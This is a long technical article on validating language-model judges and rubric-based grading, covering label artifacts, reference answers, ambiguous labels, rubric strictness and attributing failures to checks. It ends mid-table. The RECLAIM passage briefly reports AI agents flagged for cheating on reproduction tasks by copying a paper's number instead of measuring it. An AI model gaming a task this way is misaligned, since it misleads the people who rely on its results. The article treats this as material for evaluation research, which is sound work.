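A judge can agree with the labels for reasons unrelated to quality. To rule this out, an evaluator has to test whether the judge measures what it is supposed to measure, a property psychologists call *construct validity*. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides this property into two requirements. A judge should keep its verdict when an edit doesn't affect the quality in question, and change it when an edit does.

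Chen and colleagues asked seven judges whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence. Some edits made a claim overreach, for example by extending a result from one river basin to all basins or by deleting "may". Others changed only the formatting, the tone or the order of the clauses. Three people who didn't know which sentence had been edited decided whether each edit changed what the claim asserted. Chen and colleagues had decided in advance to discard any kind of edit on which the three agreed less than 75% of the time. They had to discard both kinds that were meant to lengthen a sentence without changing its claim, partly because padding such as "as is well known" turned out to add a claim.

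Each judge's pass mark was then set so that the judge kept its verdict on at least 90% of the harmless edits. On average, the judges kept their verdicts on 94.5% of the harmless edits but changed them on only 31.9% of the edits that mattered. The best judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, changed its verdict on 56.1% of the edits that mattered. The judges did worst on deleted hedges, changing their verdicts only 21% of the time. A stronger judge or a finer scale could do better, because most of the seven judges are small, cheap models, and a judge may detect a change without moving its score far enough to cross the pass mark.

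Testing whether a judge gives the same verdict twice can't reveal this problem, because a judge that approved everything would be consistent. In another experiment by Usami and colleagues, the judge Qwen2.5-32B saw 102 pairs of identical answers under each of two prompts and never preferred one copy to the other. When the answers in a pair differed in quality, it chose the right one 82.4% of the time with a neutral prompt but 58.8% of the time with a strict one.

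To run a small version of this test, the company can take answers that its labelers called good and damage some of them, for example by changing a refund deadline or removing a necessary warning. It can then reformat the others without changing their content. The judge should reject the damaged answers and still approve the reformatted ones.

The labels themselves can be at fault. Chen and colleagues trained simple programs to predict which of two answers was labelled better in public datasets, using only surface features such as length, punctuation and formatting. The programs were right 55% to 67% of the time on four datasets, where guessing would give 50%. (Chen and colleagues report this range for five datasets, but one contains no pairs.) In RewardBench, a widely used test of reward models, always choosing the shorter answer is right 59.7% of the time, even though its designers tried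 to control for length. A judge that scores 65% on such a dataset may not be measuring quality at all. The company should check how well answer length alone predicts its own labels before trusting a judge's agreement with them.

The dataset that surface features predicted best, at 67.4%, was the human votes from MT-Bench. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues reported in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* that a strong model judge agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other, which helped to make model judges standard. That finding concerned which answer people preferred, and people may prefer an answer partly for its length or layout. Chen and colleagues could not tell how far such preferences explain the 67.4%.

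### Judges that don't know the answer

A judge of correctness has a further problem when it can't answer the question itself. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) had finance professionals write 160 questions with full answers, and added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench. GPT-4 had written MT-Bench's reference answers to those 40 questions, and 15 of the answers were wrong or badly reasoned. Six models answered all 200 questions, and three people marked each of the 1,200 answers as correct or incorrect.

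Krumdick and colleagues compared judges' verdicts with human ones, separating the questions each judge had answered correctly from those it had got wrong. When GPT-4o graded single answers without a reference, its kappa was 0.46 on questions it had answered correctly and 0.16 on those it had got wrong. On the questions it had got wrong, letting it write its own reference made little difference (0.13), but giving it an expert's reference raised its kappa to 0.81. Without a reference, the other four judges also did worse on the questions they had got wrong.

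These models date from 2024 or earlier, and current judges can answer many more questions. But people also use them on harder work, so the company should still find out which of its questions the judge can answer and report error rates separately for those it can't. The published kappas may also be somewhat inflated, because Krumdick and colleagues left out the 14% of cases on which their annotators reached no clear verdict.

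A model can write the reference answers, but a person needs to check them. On the questions that GPT-4o could answer, the judges together had a kappa of 0.69 when given human-written references and 0.61 when given GPT-4o answers that people had confirmed were correct. Kappa was 0.46 with no reference and 0.21 with a deliberately wrong one. Unchecked model-written references may therefore make a judge worse than giving it none. Krumdick and colleagues also warn that a judge becomes more lenient toward its own answers when it uses a reference that it wrote.

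### Answers with more than one defensible rating

Some answers have no single correct label. Two careful people can disagree about whether a blunt reply is rude, and one person may think either verdict is fair. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) shows what happens when an evaluator makes people choose one option anyway and treats the majority's choice as the truth.

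Suppose 30 out of 100 answers could fairly go either way, but people who have to choose tend to pass them, so the majority label is "pass" on all 30. One judge marks all 30 as fails and makes no mistakes on the other 70, so it agrees with the labels 70% of the time. Another judge passes all 30 and gets 10 of the clear cases wrong, so it agrees 90% of the time. An evaluator who picks the judge with the higher agreement will pick the one that got 10 clear cases wrong.

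Guerdan and colleagues tested five commercial models that rated the toxicity of text, and found that the usual method selected a judge that performed 34% worse than the one their own method selected. They recommend letting raters select every option they consider reasonable. The company could do this by adding an "either" option to its labeling form. It could then count as errors only the verdicts that no labeler would defend, and compute each system's share of good answers twice, counting the "either" answers first as good and then as bad. If B leads both times, the borderline answers don't affect the ranking.

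Dropping these answers from the sample is simpler, but it makes the judge look better than it will be in use. The judge still has to grade such answers in the real evaluation, and one system may produce more of them than the other.

### A judge that is close to guessing

Research proposals are an extreme case because experts disagree about them and nobody can look up the answer. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can predict which of two AI safety research proposals an experienced researcher would prefer. Ten researchers scored 135 model-written proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers scoring each proposal. In an initial comparison, the researchers' preferences between proposals matched only 53% of the time, about the rate expected by chance.

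The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The recorded discussions included both misreadings and defensible differences, which an evaluator has to tell apart. In 17% of cases, one researcher had misread the proposal, which a conversation can fix. In 23%, they had different expectations about matters such as how well a technique would work, and in 21% they weighed importance, tractability and novelty differently. These last two kinds of disagreement are defensible, and discussion may not resolve them, however long it continues.

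Baig and colleagues kept only the pairs in which one researcher was strongly confident about both proposals and had scored them at least two points apart. That left 92 pairs, and they estimate that other researchers would agree with the label 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and the weakest about 41%.

With 92 pairs, guessing would score between about 40% and 60% in 19 tests out of 20. The true range is somewhat wider, because some proposals appear in as many as ten pairs, so Fable 5's result is barely distinguishable from chance. The 77% is also rough, because it is based on 85 pairs and on comparisons simulated from separate scores. It applies only to pairs that Baig and colleagues selected for being clear. On the unselected proposals, the researchers agreed too little for their labels to be used to test a judge. The labels also record only preferences,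 because nobody carried out the proposals to see which research turned out better.

The models did poorly partly because they focused on how well each proposal answered its question, which the rubric told graders not to do. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, accuracy rose by 17 points on the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question.

A judge this weak understates real differences. If experts preferred B's proposals to A's 70% of the time, a judge that agreed with the experts on 60% of pairs, regardless of which system they preferred, would prefer B's only 54% of the time (0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4). A modest bias toward A's style could then reverse the result.

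All the other frontier models that Baig and colleagues tested scored within the range expected from guessing, so a model's general ability doesn't guarantee that it can judge. An evaluator who switches judges has to measure the new one separately, but can reuse the labels from the old calibration sample.

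## Trace disagreements in rubric grading to their cause

A calibration sample shows how often the judge disagrees with the trusted labels, but not why. If the judge grades with a rubric, the disagreements have four likely causes, and each needs a different fix.

Suppose the labelers approved a reply about a refund, but the company's judge rejects it. The rubric may require the wrong things, such as a discount that the assistant has no authority to offer. It may be ambiguous. If it requires "a clear next step", readers will disagree about whether a link to a form is enough. The judge may misapply a clear rubric, for instance by failing the reply for a missing deadline when the deadline is in the reply's second line. Or the labelers may have used a convention that the rubric doesn't state. They might accept "three to five days" where the rubric requires a date, because people in customer support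 know that the bank sets the date.

To tell these apart, the company can ask a few people who know the subject but did not label the sample to apply the rubric, as written, to the disputed reply. They should have the same information as the judge but not see its verdict.

| What the new readers do | Likely cause | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| They agree with each other and against the judge | The judge misapplies the rubric | Change the judge or its instructions |
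| They split | The rubric is ambiguous | Choose one reading and write it down |
| They side with the judge, but the task doesn't include the requirement | The rubric asks for the wrong things | Delete or replace the check |
| They side with the judge, and the labelers can name the rule they used instead | The labelers used an unstated convention | Add the rule to the rubric, or relabel without it |

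The same test works when the judge passes a reply that the labelers rejected. In that case, the rubric may lack a requirement that the task includes. As with error rates, the company should run the test separately for A and B.

### Requirements that the task does not include

Asgari and colleagues measured how much the content of a rubric matters compared with the choice of judge. The judge read 72 reports on simulated cloud systems, along with an inventory of each system's true state. Twenty-four reports were correct, and the other 48 each had one planted flaw, such as a missed weakness or an invented one. A report passed only if the judge answered yes to every check in the rubric.

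Six hand-written checks per system passed 95.8% of the correct reports, while twelve that a model wrote from the same inventories passed 4.2%. Both rubrics caught every planted flaw. Nearly all the model-written checks that failed correct reports required something outside the task, such as a recommendation to disable anonymous access. Across all versions of the rubric, with the same judge and reports, the share of correct reports that passed ranged from 2% with eight model-written checks to 100% with no checks.

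Changing the judge made little difference. Three judges passed 95.8% to 100% of the correct reports with the hand-written checks, but only 0% to 4.2% with the model-written ones. Switching to a better judge would therefore have barely raised the low pass rate. All three judges were Claude models, though, and judges from different companies may differ more.

The choice of judge mattered much more when the rubric left the judge to set the standard. Asgari and colleagues also had the judges score reports from 1 to 5 on general qualities such as completeness, and required a 5 on each to pass. Claude Haiku 5.5 passed 12.5% of the correct reports, Sonnet 5.5 passed 56.2% and Opus 5.5 passed 79.2%, because the models differed in how readily they gave the top score.

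A rubric can also require too little. With no checks, Sonnet passed every report that had missed a weakness. The hand-written checks had a narrower gap. In a larger set of reports, they caught none of the 12 that left out a real weakness that whoever wrote the checks had not planned for. Their perfect result on planted flaws therefore overstates how well they would work on real reports.

### Small errors that add up

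Under an all-must-pass rule, a rubric can be too strict even if no single check looks wrong. Suppose ten checks each wrongly fail 5% of correct outputs. If their errors are independent, the share of correct outputs that pass all ten is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60.

The rubric therefore rejects about 40% of correct work, although a reviewer would find any single check right 95% of the time. That share is smaller if the checks make their errors on the same outputs.

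Asgari and colleagues found a similar loss on RAGTruth, a public dataset where annotators marked whether AI-written answers and summaries were faithful to their sources. With no checklist, the judge passed 80.6% of the faithful responses and caught 88.1% of the unfaithful ones. With ten general checks, it passed only 41.2% of the faithful responses and caught 95.0% of the unfaithful ones. One check, which forbade any inference beyond what the source directly supports, failed about half of the faithful answers to questions. The annotators had accepted light inference because combining several passages into an answer requires it.

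The combination rule caused many of the wrong rejections. When the judge read the same ten checks as a single paragraph and gave one overall verdict, it passed 75.0% of the faithful responses. Relaxing the rule can help too, but it lets through any bad output that only one check catches. The company should therefore count how many good and bad answers each check fails before it changes the rule. Asgari and colleagues give a formula for dividing credit among checks that fail the same output.

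### Revising a rubric without labels

A team with a faulty rubric may ask a model to look for gaps and ambiguities. Asgari and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 revise their hand-written checks this way for four rounds. The share of correct reports that passed fell from 97.2% to 5.6% in one run and 11.1% in another. The model had mainly added requirements that reports explain how to fix each weakness, which the task did not ask for.

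Having the model test its own rubric didn't reveal the problem. In another experiment, the model tried to repair the model-written rubric described earlier, which had passed only 5.6% of the correct reports. It wrote 72 test reports, assigned each the verdict it should receive, and had a judge grade them. In every round, the judge's verdict matched the intended one on at least 71 of them. But the pass rate for the real correct reports did not improve, because the model had included the unnecessary advice in the test reports it meant to pass.

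Labels did help. After seeing 36 labeled reports from four of the twelve simulated systems, the model revised the faulty rubric once, and the new version passed 75% of the correct reports on the other eight systems. The revised rubric also included a general check that the report mentioned every other real weakness in the inventory.

When Opus reviewed this better rubric without labels, it deleted the general check from nearly every system's rubric, calling it vague in one note. The sample had only 12 reports, but the number of unplanned omissions caught fell from 12 to 3 in one run and to 1 in another. The company should therefore rerun its calibration sample after every change to the rubric, even one that seems only to clarify the wording.

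### Clearer wording and agreement among judges

In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) tested whether disagreement between judges can help find unclear rubric wording without paying for labels. They used five judges from three companies and 129,770 grading requests. They split each rubric into clauses and found the ones on which the judges disagreed most. A model then rewrote those clauses after reading the judges' explanations. For comparison, it also rewrote the same number of other clauses, chosen at random.

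On SummEval, a set of news summaries with expert ratings, the targeted edits made the judges agree more with one another. Krippendorff's alpha, which resembles kappa but works for more than two graders, rose from 0.577 to about 0.646. Random edits did not produce this gain. But the judges' rank correlation with the expert ratings changed by only −0.007, with a 95% interval from −0.037 to 0.021, so any improvement in their agreement with the experts was probably very small.

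The model that rewrote the clauses was not given the expert ratings, so it could settle a dispute between judges by choosing a reading that the experts didn't share. Han and Kim repeated the test on medical conversations and on casual dialogue, and neither kind of agreement changed enough to meet the standards they had set in advance. On the medical conversations, they edited only 5 of the 34 criteria, which leaves less room for an effect.

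### When human examiners split too

Some ambiguities divide qualified human graders but not LLM judges. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026), three examiners and 26 language models graded the same 15 answers to a mock Thai bar exam. All had the question, the official grading rules and a model answer.

Under the rules, an answer with a correct conclusion gets 0 or 1 point if its reasoning is unusable and 7 or 8 if its reasoning is good. They don't cover an answer that reaches the correct conclusion but omits a decisive section of the law. One examiner gave the three answers with this fault 1, 1 and 2 points, while the other two examiners gave them between 6 and 8. The gap was much smaller on the other 12 answers, where the strict examiner averaged 5.5 and the others 6.3 and 6.1, so the dispute was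 mainly about how many points to deduct for the omission.

None of the 26 models adopted the strict reading, and 22 scored close to the two lenient examiners. The three models that the study examined more closely had an overall alpha of 0.77, against 0.36 for the examiners. On the ten answers to the other two questions, both groups had an alpha of 0.75. The models' higher overall agreement therefore came from the remaining question, where they converged on an answer that the rules don't supply.

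The study has only 15 answers and one dissenting examiner, so it can't show how common either reading is among Thai examiners. But it does show how an evaluator could accidentally hide a dispute. An evaluator who chose the judge that best matched the examiners' average would get the majority reading, and the judge's consistency would make the scores look more certain than they are. Only the people responsible for the exam can decide how much the omission should lower the score. Until they do, an evaluator can count the disputed answers both ways, like those that labelers mark "either".

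### Conventions that the rubric does not state

In *Autorubric*, a paper on their open-source grading software, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) had Gemini 3 Flash grade students' chemistry answers one criterion at a time. On whether a student "partially explains" a relationship between two kinds of energy, the model agreed with the teaching assistants on only 5 of 32 answers, even though it had seen five graded examples. When they disagreed, the model usually gave credit that the teaching assistants had withheld.

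The scoring suggests why. Another criterion gives about two points for a full explanation, and the partial one gives about one. The points add up to the question's maximum of roughly eight only if a student can't earn both, so the assistants probably gave partial credit only for incomplete explanations. A judge that sees only the partial criterion can reasonably conclude that a full explanation satisfies it too. If that is what happened, the judge followed the text, and the fix is to state that a student can't earn points for both criteria.

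A convention like this can make many judges appear wrong at once. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compares language-model judges from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek with Jev, a model that returns only a probability for each permitted answer. On a sample of the cases where Jev was most confident but disagreed with the human label, the other judges gave the same answer as Jev 96.0% of the time. If their errors had been independent of Jev's, the rate would have been about 50.3%. Adding judges to a panel therefore does little to correct errors like these.

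Some of these shared errors probably reflect unstated conventions. On essays by English learners, Jev matched the raters' score on a five-level scale only 13.4% of the time. When Rao and Callison-Burch moved all of its scores up one level, it matched 50.4% of the time, about as often as the two raters matched each other. Such a consistent gap suggests that the raters and the judges used different standards. The raters had trained on learners' essays and may have read "some errors in grammar" relative to other learners, while the judges compared the essays with native writing.

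Rao and Callison-Burch call this explanation exploratory, and one result counts against it. Perplexity's Decider, a model of the same type as Jev, received the same text and matched 51.0% of the scores without any adjustment, so the written criteria do not force a model to score low. Rewriting the levels or adding sample essays would test the explanation, but the study included neither test.

A convention for missing data is easier to identify. One criterion was whether a chat reply made good use of a supplied fact, but 18 of the replies had no supplied fact to use. The human raters passed all 18, and Jev failed 16. The text supports Jev's verdict, while the raters seem to have treated the criterion as not applicable.

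The trusted label can also be plainly wrong. Two of three raters called an answer "entirely accurate" although it said that an SD card doesn't require a power supply. All the judges correctly called it partially accurate. When judges agree with each other but not with the label, the label is worth rechecking, but someone still has to read the answer to find out which is wrong.

### Differences in leniency

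When two judges disagree about whether an output meets a criterion, either the criterion is ambiguous or at least one judge has misapplied it. *Autorubric* also compares Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Gemini 3 Flash as judges of reports from three AI research assistants. The two judges disagreed on 600 of 2,793 verdicts, and in 452 of those (75%), Gemini passed what Sonnet had failed.

The table shows the average share of criteria that each system met, weighted by importance.

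| System | Sonnet 4.5 as judge | Gemini 3 Flash as judge | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini DeepResearch | 69.2% | 81.0% | 11.8 points |
| OpenAI DeepResearch | 62.0% | 77.1% | 15.1 points |
| Grok3 DeepSearch | 57.9% | 61.8% | 3.9 points |

Both judges ranked the systems in the same order, but the gap between the top two was statistically significant only with Sonnet as the judge. Compared with Sonnet, Gemini raised OpenAI's score more than the leader's, which nearly halved the lead.

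Leniency doesn't always affect a ranking. In *MedPsy* (2026), three judges differed in how strictly they applied the same medical criteria, but all three ranked the new models under test in the same order.

No person checked the disputed verdicts, so the 75% figure doesn't show which judge was right. Part of the disagreement may also come from the criteria. The judges disagreed on 27.9% of verdicts for criteria that called for critical analysis, compared with about 14% to 15% for criteria about depth or lists of items. The depth and list groups are small, and Rao and Callison-Burch sorted the criteria by keyword, so this is only a hint of where to look for ambiguity.

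Grading the same output twice can help isolate the judge's own mistakes. In the study of Jev, OpenAI's judge graded 82 items twice and changed its verdict on 11, so at least one of its two verdicts on each of those 11 was wrong.

### Physicians and model graders on HealthBench

OpenAI's HealthBench uses criteria written by physicians to grade responses to 5,000 medical conversations. To test its model grader, GPT-4.1, OpenAI compared the grader's verdicts with those of physicians on 34 criteria that recur across conversations. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports that agreement ranged from 55% to 75%, both among physicians and between the grader and physicians. The grader therefore agreed with a physician about as often as another physician did. This supports using the grader in place of one more physician, but it doesn't show whether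 the grader or the physician is right when they differ.

Borgohain and Mariathas analyzed 60,896 of the physicians' judgments to find out why the physicians disagreed. Usually two physicians graded each case, and they disagreed on 22.5% of cases. Differences in overall strictness explained only 2.4% of the variation in their grades, so removing a few harsh or lenient graders would do little to reduce disagreement.

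Missing context or ambiguous phrasing in the conversation multiplied the odds of disagreement by 2.55, while genuine medical uncertainty had no detectable effect. This suggests that test authors could prevent some disagreements by supplying the missing details. The benefit would be limited because these features explain only about 3% of the variation.

Later results are less favorable to model graders. *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese version of the benchmark, checked graders on 52 of the original English cases using balanced F1, a measure of agreement that gives passes and fails equal weight. The model graders scored about 0.67 against the physicians, who scored 0.728 against one another. When Han and Kim gave their five judges HealthBench's official grading prompt instead of the criteria alone, the majority verdict's agreement with physicians fell by 0.062 on a similar F1 measure.

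HealthBench Professional, the successor to HealthBench, covers questions that clinicians ask in their work. Its makers selected 525 cases from 15,079 conversations and gave each a rubric with points for good content and deductions for bad (*MDIA*, 2026). The scoring also adjusts for response length because length can influence automated grades (*InclusionMed*, 2026). Since the rubrics are specific to each case, the agreement figures for HealthBench's 34 shared criteria do not apply to them, and the new benchmark needs its own calibration sample.

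## Find which check decided each item

In the company's evaluation of A and B, each item has only one check. Tests decide the program-checked tasks, the judge decides the open-ended answers, and the two kinds of results are combined only in the total. Many evaluations instead apply several checks to the same output, so an evaluator has to find out which check decided each result.

### Change one result and hold the rest fixed

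To find out whether a check decided an output's verdict, the evaluator changes that check's result, keeps the other results the same and reapplies the combination rule. If the verdict changes, the check was a deciding check for that output. This requires no regrading, so a program can do it for thousands of outputs in seconds.

The pipeline must have saved each check's result, though, and some checks may never have run on some items. In *StudyBench*, the judge runs only on answers that the rules reject. An evaluator would have to run the judge on an accepted answer to find out what the verdict would have been if the rules had rejected it.

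Unlike a pass or fail, a numerical score can change by any amount. Setting the score to the top or bottom of its scale shows whether the check could ever decide the item. Changing it by the size of error found in the calibration sample shows whether a plausible error could decide the item. Only this second test can establish that a verdict is proxy-decided.

| Combination rule | When the judge's result decides the verdict |
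|---|---|
| All must pass, or the judge has a veto | The output passes everything else |
| Weighted sum with a pass mark | The other scores leave the total near the mark |
| Judge breaks ties | The other checks rate the outputs equally |
| Judge can reverse a rejection | The other checks reject the output |
| One score scales another | The change in the scaled total crosses the pass mark |
| Judge's score is only diagnostic | Never |

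### What the test finds in real pipelines

Maganti, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *MLIRBench*, use a weighted sum. They show a language model two versions of a program written in a format that compilers use internally. The model has to predict whether the two will behave the same, behave differently or fail to run. Running both programs establishes the correct label. A judge then scores the model's prediction of the output, *r*, from 0 to 10, and its explanation, *q*, from 0 to 4. The total is

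*S* = (100/3) × (*L* + *r*/10 + *q*/4),

where *L* is 1 for a correct label and 0 for a wrong one.

The label is therefore worth 33.3 points and the other two scores up to 66.7. The benchmark sets no pass mark, but suppose a user required 60 points. An answer with the wrong label could still pass if the judge gave it full marks.

An answer with the correct label, 5 for the output and 3 for the explanation gets 75 points. Setting any one of these to zero would bring the total below 60, so each could decide the verdict. But if the calibration sample shows that the judge is rarely off by more than one point on either scale, its plausible errors could lower the total by at most 11.7 points. The answer would still pass with 63.3, so the judge's error does not decide the verdict.

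The judge also has less influence on some items than the formula implies. When one of the programs fails to run, code rather than the judge sets *r*, to 10 if the model predicted the failure and to 0 if it didn't, so the judge controls only the explanation score.

A veto works differently because it can cancel everything else. In *RECLAIM*, Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) asked four AI agents to reproduce one result from each of 100 machine-learning papers. A language model audits each run's logs and outputs and scores the run from 0 to 10. A score of 8 or more counts as a reproduction. The model also flags suspected cheating, such as copying a number from the paper instead of measuring it. If any flag has high severity, the scoring code sets the score to zero, even when the agent's result matches the paper's.

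The code saves the score it replaced, so an evaluator can see what would have happened without the flag. If the saved score is 8 or more, the flag decided that the run was not a reproduction. If it is 4, the run would have failed anyway. The code also saves the original score in the same field when it lowers a score for lack of evidence that the experiment ran, so the evaluator also has to check that the run has a high-severity flag.

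The field can be empty even when the flag lowered the score, because the grading instructions require the auditor itself to give zero to a run with a high-severity flag. If the auditor does so, the code has no higher score to save, and the evaluator can't tell what the run would have received without the flag. The auditor should therefore record a score for the reproduction before it considers the flags.

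High-severity flags disqualified 53 of the 400 runs, but some of those runs had already failed. In three of them, the agent ran the right experiment but missed the target, and the only high-severity flag was for a claim in the agent's report. Removing that flag could have restored partial credit but would not have made the run a reproduction. So whether a check decided an item can depend on which verdict the evaluator means.

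Both the flag and its severity are proxy judgments. To test the auditor, Salunkhe and colleagues had people grade the 396 runs that started, one person per run. The auditor's reproduction verdicts had an F1 score of 0.82 against those grades. F1 is high only if people accept most of the reproductions the auditor accepts, and the auditor accepts most of those people accept. It doesn't show how often a high-severity flag is right, which people would have to measure by rechecking the flagged runs separately.

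In Tang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *FinReportBench*, one judged score scales another. The benchmark grades AI-written financial reports on 35 items. Four items check that the document is readable and unbroken, and failing a required one sets the total to zero. Four "identity" items check that it looks like institutional research rather than, for instance, a web page. The other 27 check its completeness, including its sources and compliance statements. For a readable report, the published formula simplifies to

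total = *I* × (*d*₁ + *g*₂) / (*d*₁ + *d*₂),

where *I* is the percentage of identity points earned, *d*₁ and *d*₂ are the identity and completeness points available, and *g*₂ is the completeness points earned. The total is proportional to the identity score, so halving that score halves the total.

Suppose every item had the same weight, and a report passed 2 of the 4 identity items and 18 of the 27 completeness items. Its total would be 50 × 22/31, or 35.5. Passing one more completeness item would raise the total to 37.1, while passing one more identity item would raise it to 53.2, a gain eleven times as large. If the report failed all four identity items, no completeness item could change its total. An item's weight alone doesn't show its effect, so an evaluator has to run the test on each report.

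When different models judged the same reports, they agreed on about 92% to 94% of item decisions. Those figures cover all 35 items, so they could hide poorer agreement on the identity items, where one changed decision can raise a total by half. Every model averaged 0% or 1% credit on one identity item. If the judge is wrong about that item, or if the item requires something a good report doesn't need, the error lowers almost every total. A judge grades every item in this benchmark, so the test can only show which judgment decided a result.

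*Verifiable Benchmarking of Long-Horizon Spatial Biology* (Diks, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI agents can work out a particular biological conclusion from raw data on gene activity in different parts of a tissue. A program compares the agent's structured answer with the expected one, and this comparison alone decides whether the run passes. Four language models also score the agent's work against a rubric of important steps, but these scores only show how far it got.

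Runs that passed averaged 72.2% on the rubric scored by the judges, and runs that failed averaged 45.8%, so the scores do help predict which runs pass. But only 34.2% of the tenth of runs with the highest rubric scores passed. Gemini 3.5 Flash tied for the most passes, with 8 out of 72, and averaged 46.5% on the rubric. GPT-5.4, run with the same software, passed 4 out of 72 but averaged about 63%. With so few passes, we can't say which model is better, but using the rubric as the verdict would have put GPT-5.4 well ahead.

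Keeping judges out of the verdict also means they can't correct the program's mistakes. Diks and colleagues acknowledge that their program rejects some valid conclusions they did not anticipate. They use the rubric scores to find tasks whose expected answers may need another look. If they change an answer as a result, the judges indirectly influence later verdicts, so an evaluator who does this should record such changes.

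### How to divide the blame for a failed output

When an output must pass every check and fails two, neither is a deciding check, because the output would still fail if only one of them had passed. Counting only deciding checks leaves these failures out, and counting every failed check counts them twice.

Asgari and colleagues solve this with the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among the players who produced it. Here the players are the checks and the result is the failure. If the checks are added one at a time, in random order, to an empty rubric that passes everything, the output fails at the first check that rejects it, and later checks make no difference. A check's share of the failure is the proportion of all possible orders in which it turns the pass into a fail.

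If *k* checks reject the output, each of them is equally likely to arrive before the others. Each therefore gets

share = 1/*k*,

and the checks that passed the output get nothing. The shares for one failed output add up to 1, so the shares for a whole set add up to the number of failures. The evaluator doesn't have to simulate any orders, only count how many checks failed each output. This equal split doesn't apply to weighted sums, where one failed check can matter more than another.

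The method assumes that the judge would answer each check the same way if the others were missing. Asgari and colleagues tested this by placing the same checks in shorter and longer lists. Between 2.1% and 3.5% of the answers changed, close to the 0% to 3.2% that changed when the judge graded with the same rubric again.

Suppose the company gives an assistant 100 coding tasks, and each solution has to pass both a test and a judged check on whether it follows the customer's instructions.

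| Result | Outputs | Test's share | Judge's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes both | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Fails the test only | 18 | 18 | 0 |
| Fails the judged check only | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| Fails both | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Total | 100 | 23 | 17 |

The judge rejected 22 outputs and has a share of 17, but it alone decided only 12 failures. Only those 12 would pass if the company dropped the judged check. If the company can relabel only a few failures to look for the judge's mistakes, it should start with them, because correcting the judge's result on any of the other 28 failures would not change the verdict.

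Trusted labels make the shares more useful because they separate bad outputs caught from good outputs wrongly failed. Suppose labelers find that, of the 12 outputs only the judge failed, 4 are good and 8 are bad, and that all 10 outputs that failed both checks are bad. The judge's share is then 13 bad outputs caught (8 plus half of the 10) and 4 good outputs wrongly failed. Without the judge, the company would let through 8 more bad outputs and 4 more good ones.

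Finding the outputs that failed only one check also shows how much a more lenient rule would change the results. When Asgari and colleagues allowed reports on simulated cloud systems to fail one check in a model-written rubric and still pass, the number of correct reports that passed rose from 2 to 25 out of 36, so a single check had decided the verdict on each of those 23 additional reports.

The same counts can show whether a revision is removing the wrong checks. Across 12 series of revisions, models deleted 186 checks from rubrics for these reports. Of the deleted checks, 78 had each been the only one to catch some flawed report, while only 2 had contributed to failing a correct report. Most of the deletions therefore did not make the rubrics fairer to correct reports, and many let flawed reports through.

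The company has to recalculate the shares after each deletion, because they depend on which other checks remain. If two checks catch the same bad output and no others do, the company can safely delete either one but not both.

A check with no credit may still guard against a fault that is missing from the labeled sample. Asgari and colleagues tried a rule against deleting any check that alone caught a flawed report. The rule didn't protect the general check for unlisted weaknesses, because each system had only one report that could show that check's value, and they had withheld its label. The share of unplanned omissions caught fell from 100% to between 25% and 50%. When they also barred the model from deleting or rewriting any check written by people or learned from labels, the share stayed at 100%.

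### Splitting a judgment raises its share

In the invented case, suppose the company replaces its judged check with three narrower ones, and all three fail the same 22 outputs as before. No verdict changes, but the 10 outputs that also fail the test now fail four checks instead of two, so the test's share of each falls from a half to a quarter. Its total share drops from 23 to 20.5, and the judge's rises from 17 to 19.5. With four judged checks, both shares would be 20, and with more than four, the judge would appear to be the main cause of failure.

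Splitting has the opposite effect on the one-change test. The 12 outputs that only the judge rejected now have three failed checks each, so changing any one check leaves the output failing. By this test, no judged check would count as having decided a verdict, even though all 12 failures still depend on the judge.

The company should therefore repeat both calculations by type of check, treating all the judged checks as one check that fails if any of them fails. The shares then return to 23 and 17, and the judge again decides 12 failures. The separate shares are still useful for finding a faulty criterion, but the grouped ones show how much the result depends on the judge. Grouping also makes sense because the judge may make the same mistake on several criteria, for example if it misreads the solution.

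### A lenient judge's errors are among the passes

When an output passes under a rule that requires every check to pass, changing any one check's result would make the output fail. In the invented case, the test and the judge are therefore both deciding checks for all 60 passes. The Shapley shares don't apply to these outputs, because there is no failure to divide among the checks.

Suppose labelers reread the 60 passes and find 9 that the judge should have rejected. The shares are still 23 and 17. If the judge had rejected all 9, it would have decided 21 failures instead of 12.

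A judge that approved everything would have a share of zero. All 12 outputs that now fail only because of the judge would pass, and the test would account for all 28 remaining failures. Someone who looked only at the shares could conclude that the judge had no effect on the results, even though it had approved every bad output that the test missed.

To find these errors, the company has to label some of the outputs that passed. Under this rule, a wrong approval from the judge matters only if the output also passes the test. The company should therefore measure the judge's specificity on bad outputs that passed the test. Specificity measured on all bad outputs could be too high, because solutions that fail the test may have faults that are easier for the judge to catch.

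### Limiting what the judge can overrule

An evaluator can keep the same judge but have it decide fewer items. Zhang and colleagues tested this in August 2026, in the experiment described in the first section, by changing only the rule for choosing among the candidate answers.

When the judge chose freely, it decided every question on which the candidates gave different answers. Under the restricted rule for questions based on documents, the judge's choice replaced the majority's answer only if the documents contained the judge's choice word for word and did not contain the majority's answer. If the documents contained neither, the rule could use a third answer that a model had derived separately, provided the documents contained that answer.

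Zhang and colleagues developed this rule on 120 questions from HotpotQA, where each question requires facts from several documents. They then tested it once on 30 new questions without changing it further. They also ran larger comparisons on 300 HotpotQA questions and 500 school arithmetic problems from GSM8K. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| How the answer was chosen | HotpotQA, 30 questions | HotpotQA, 300 questions | GSM8K, 500 questions |
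|---|---|---|---|
| First candidate | 13.3% | 15.3% | 55.4% |
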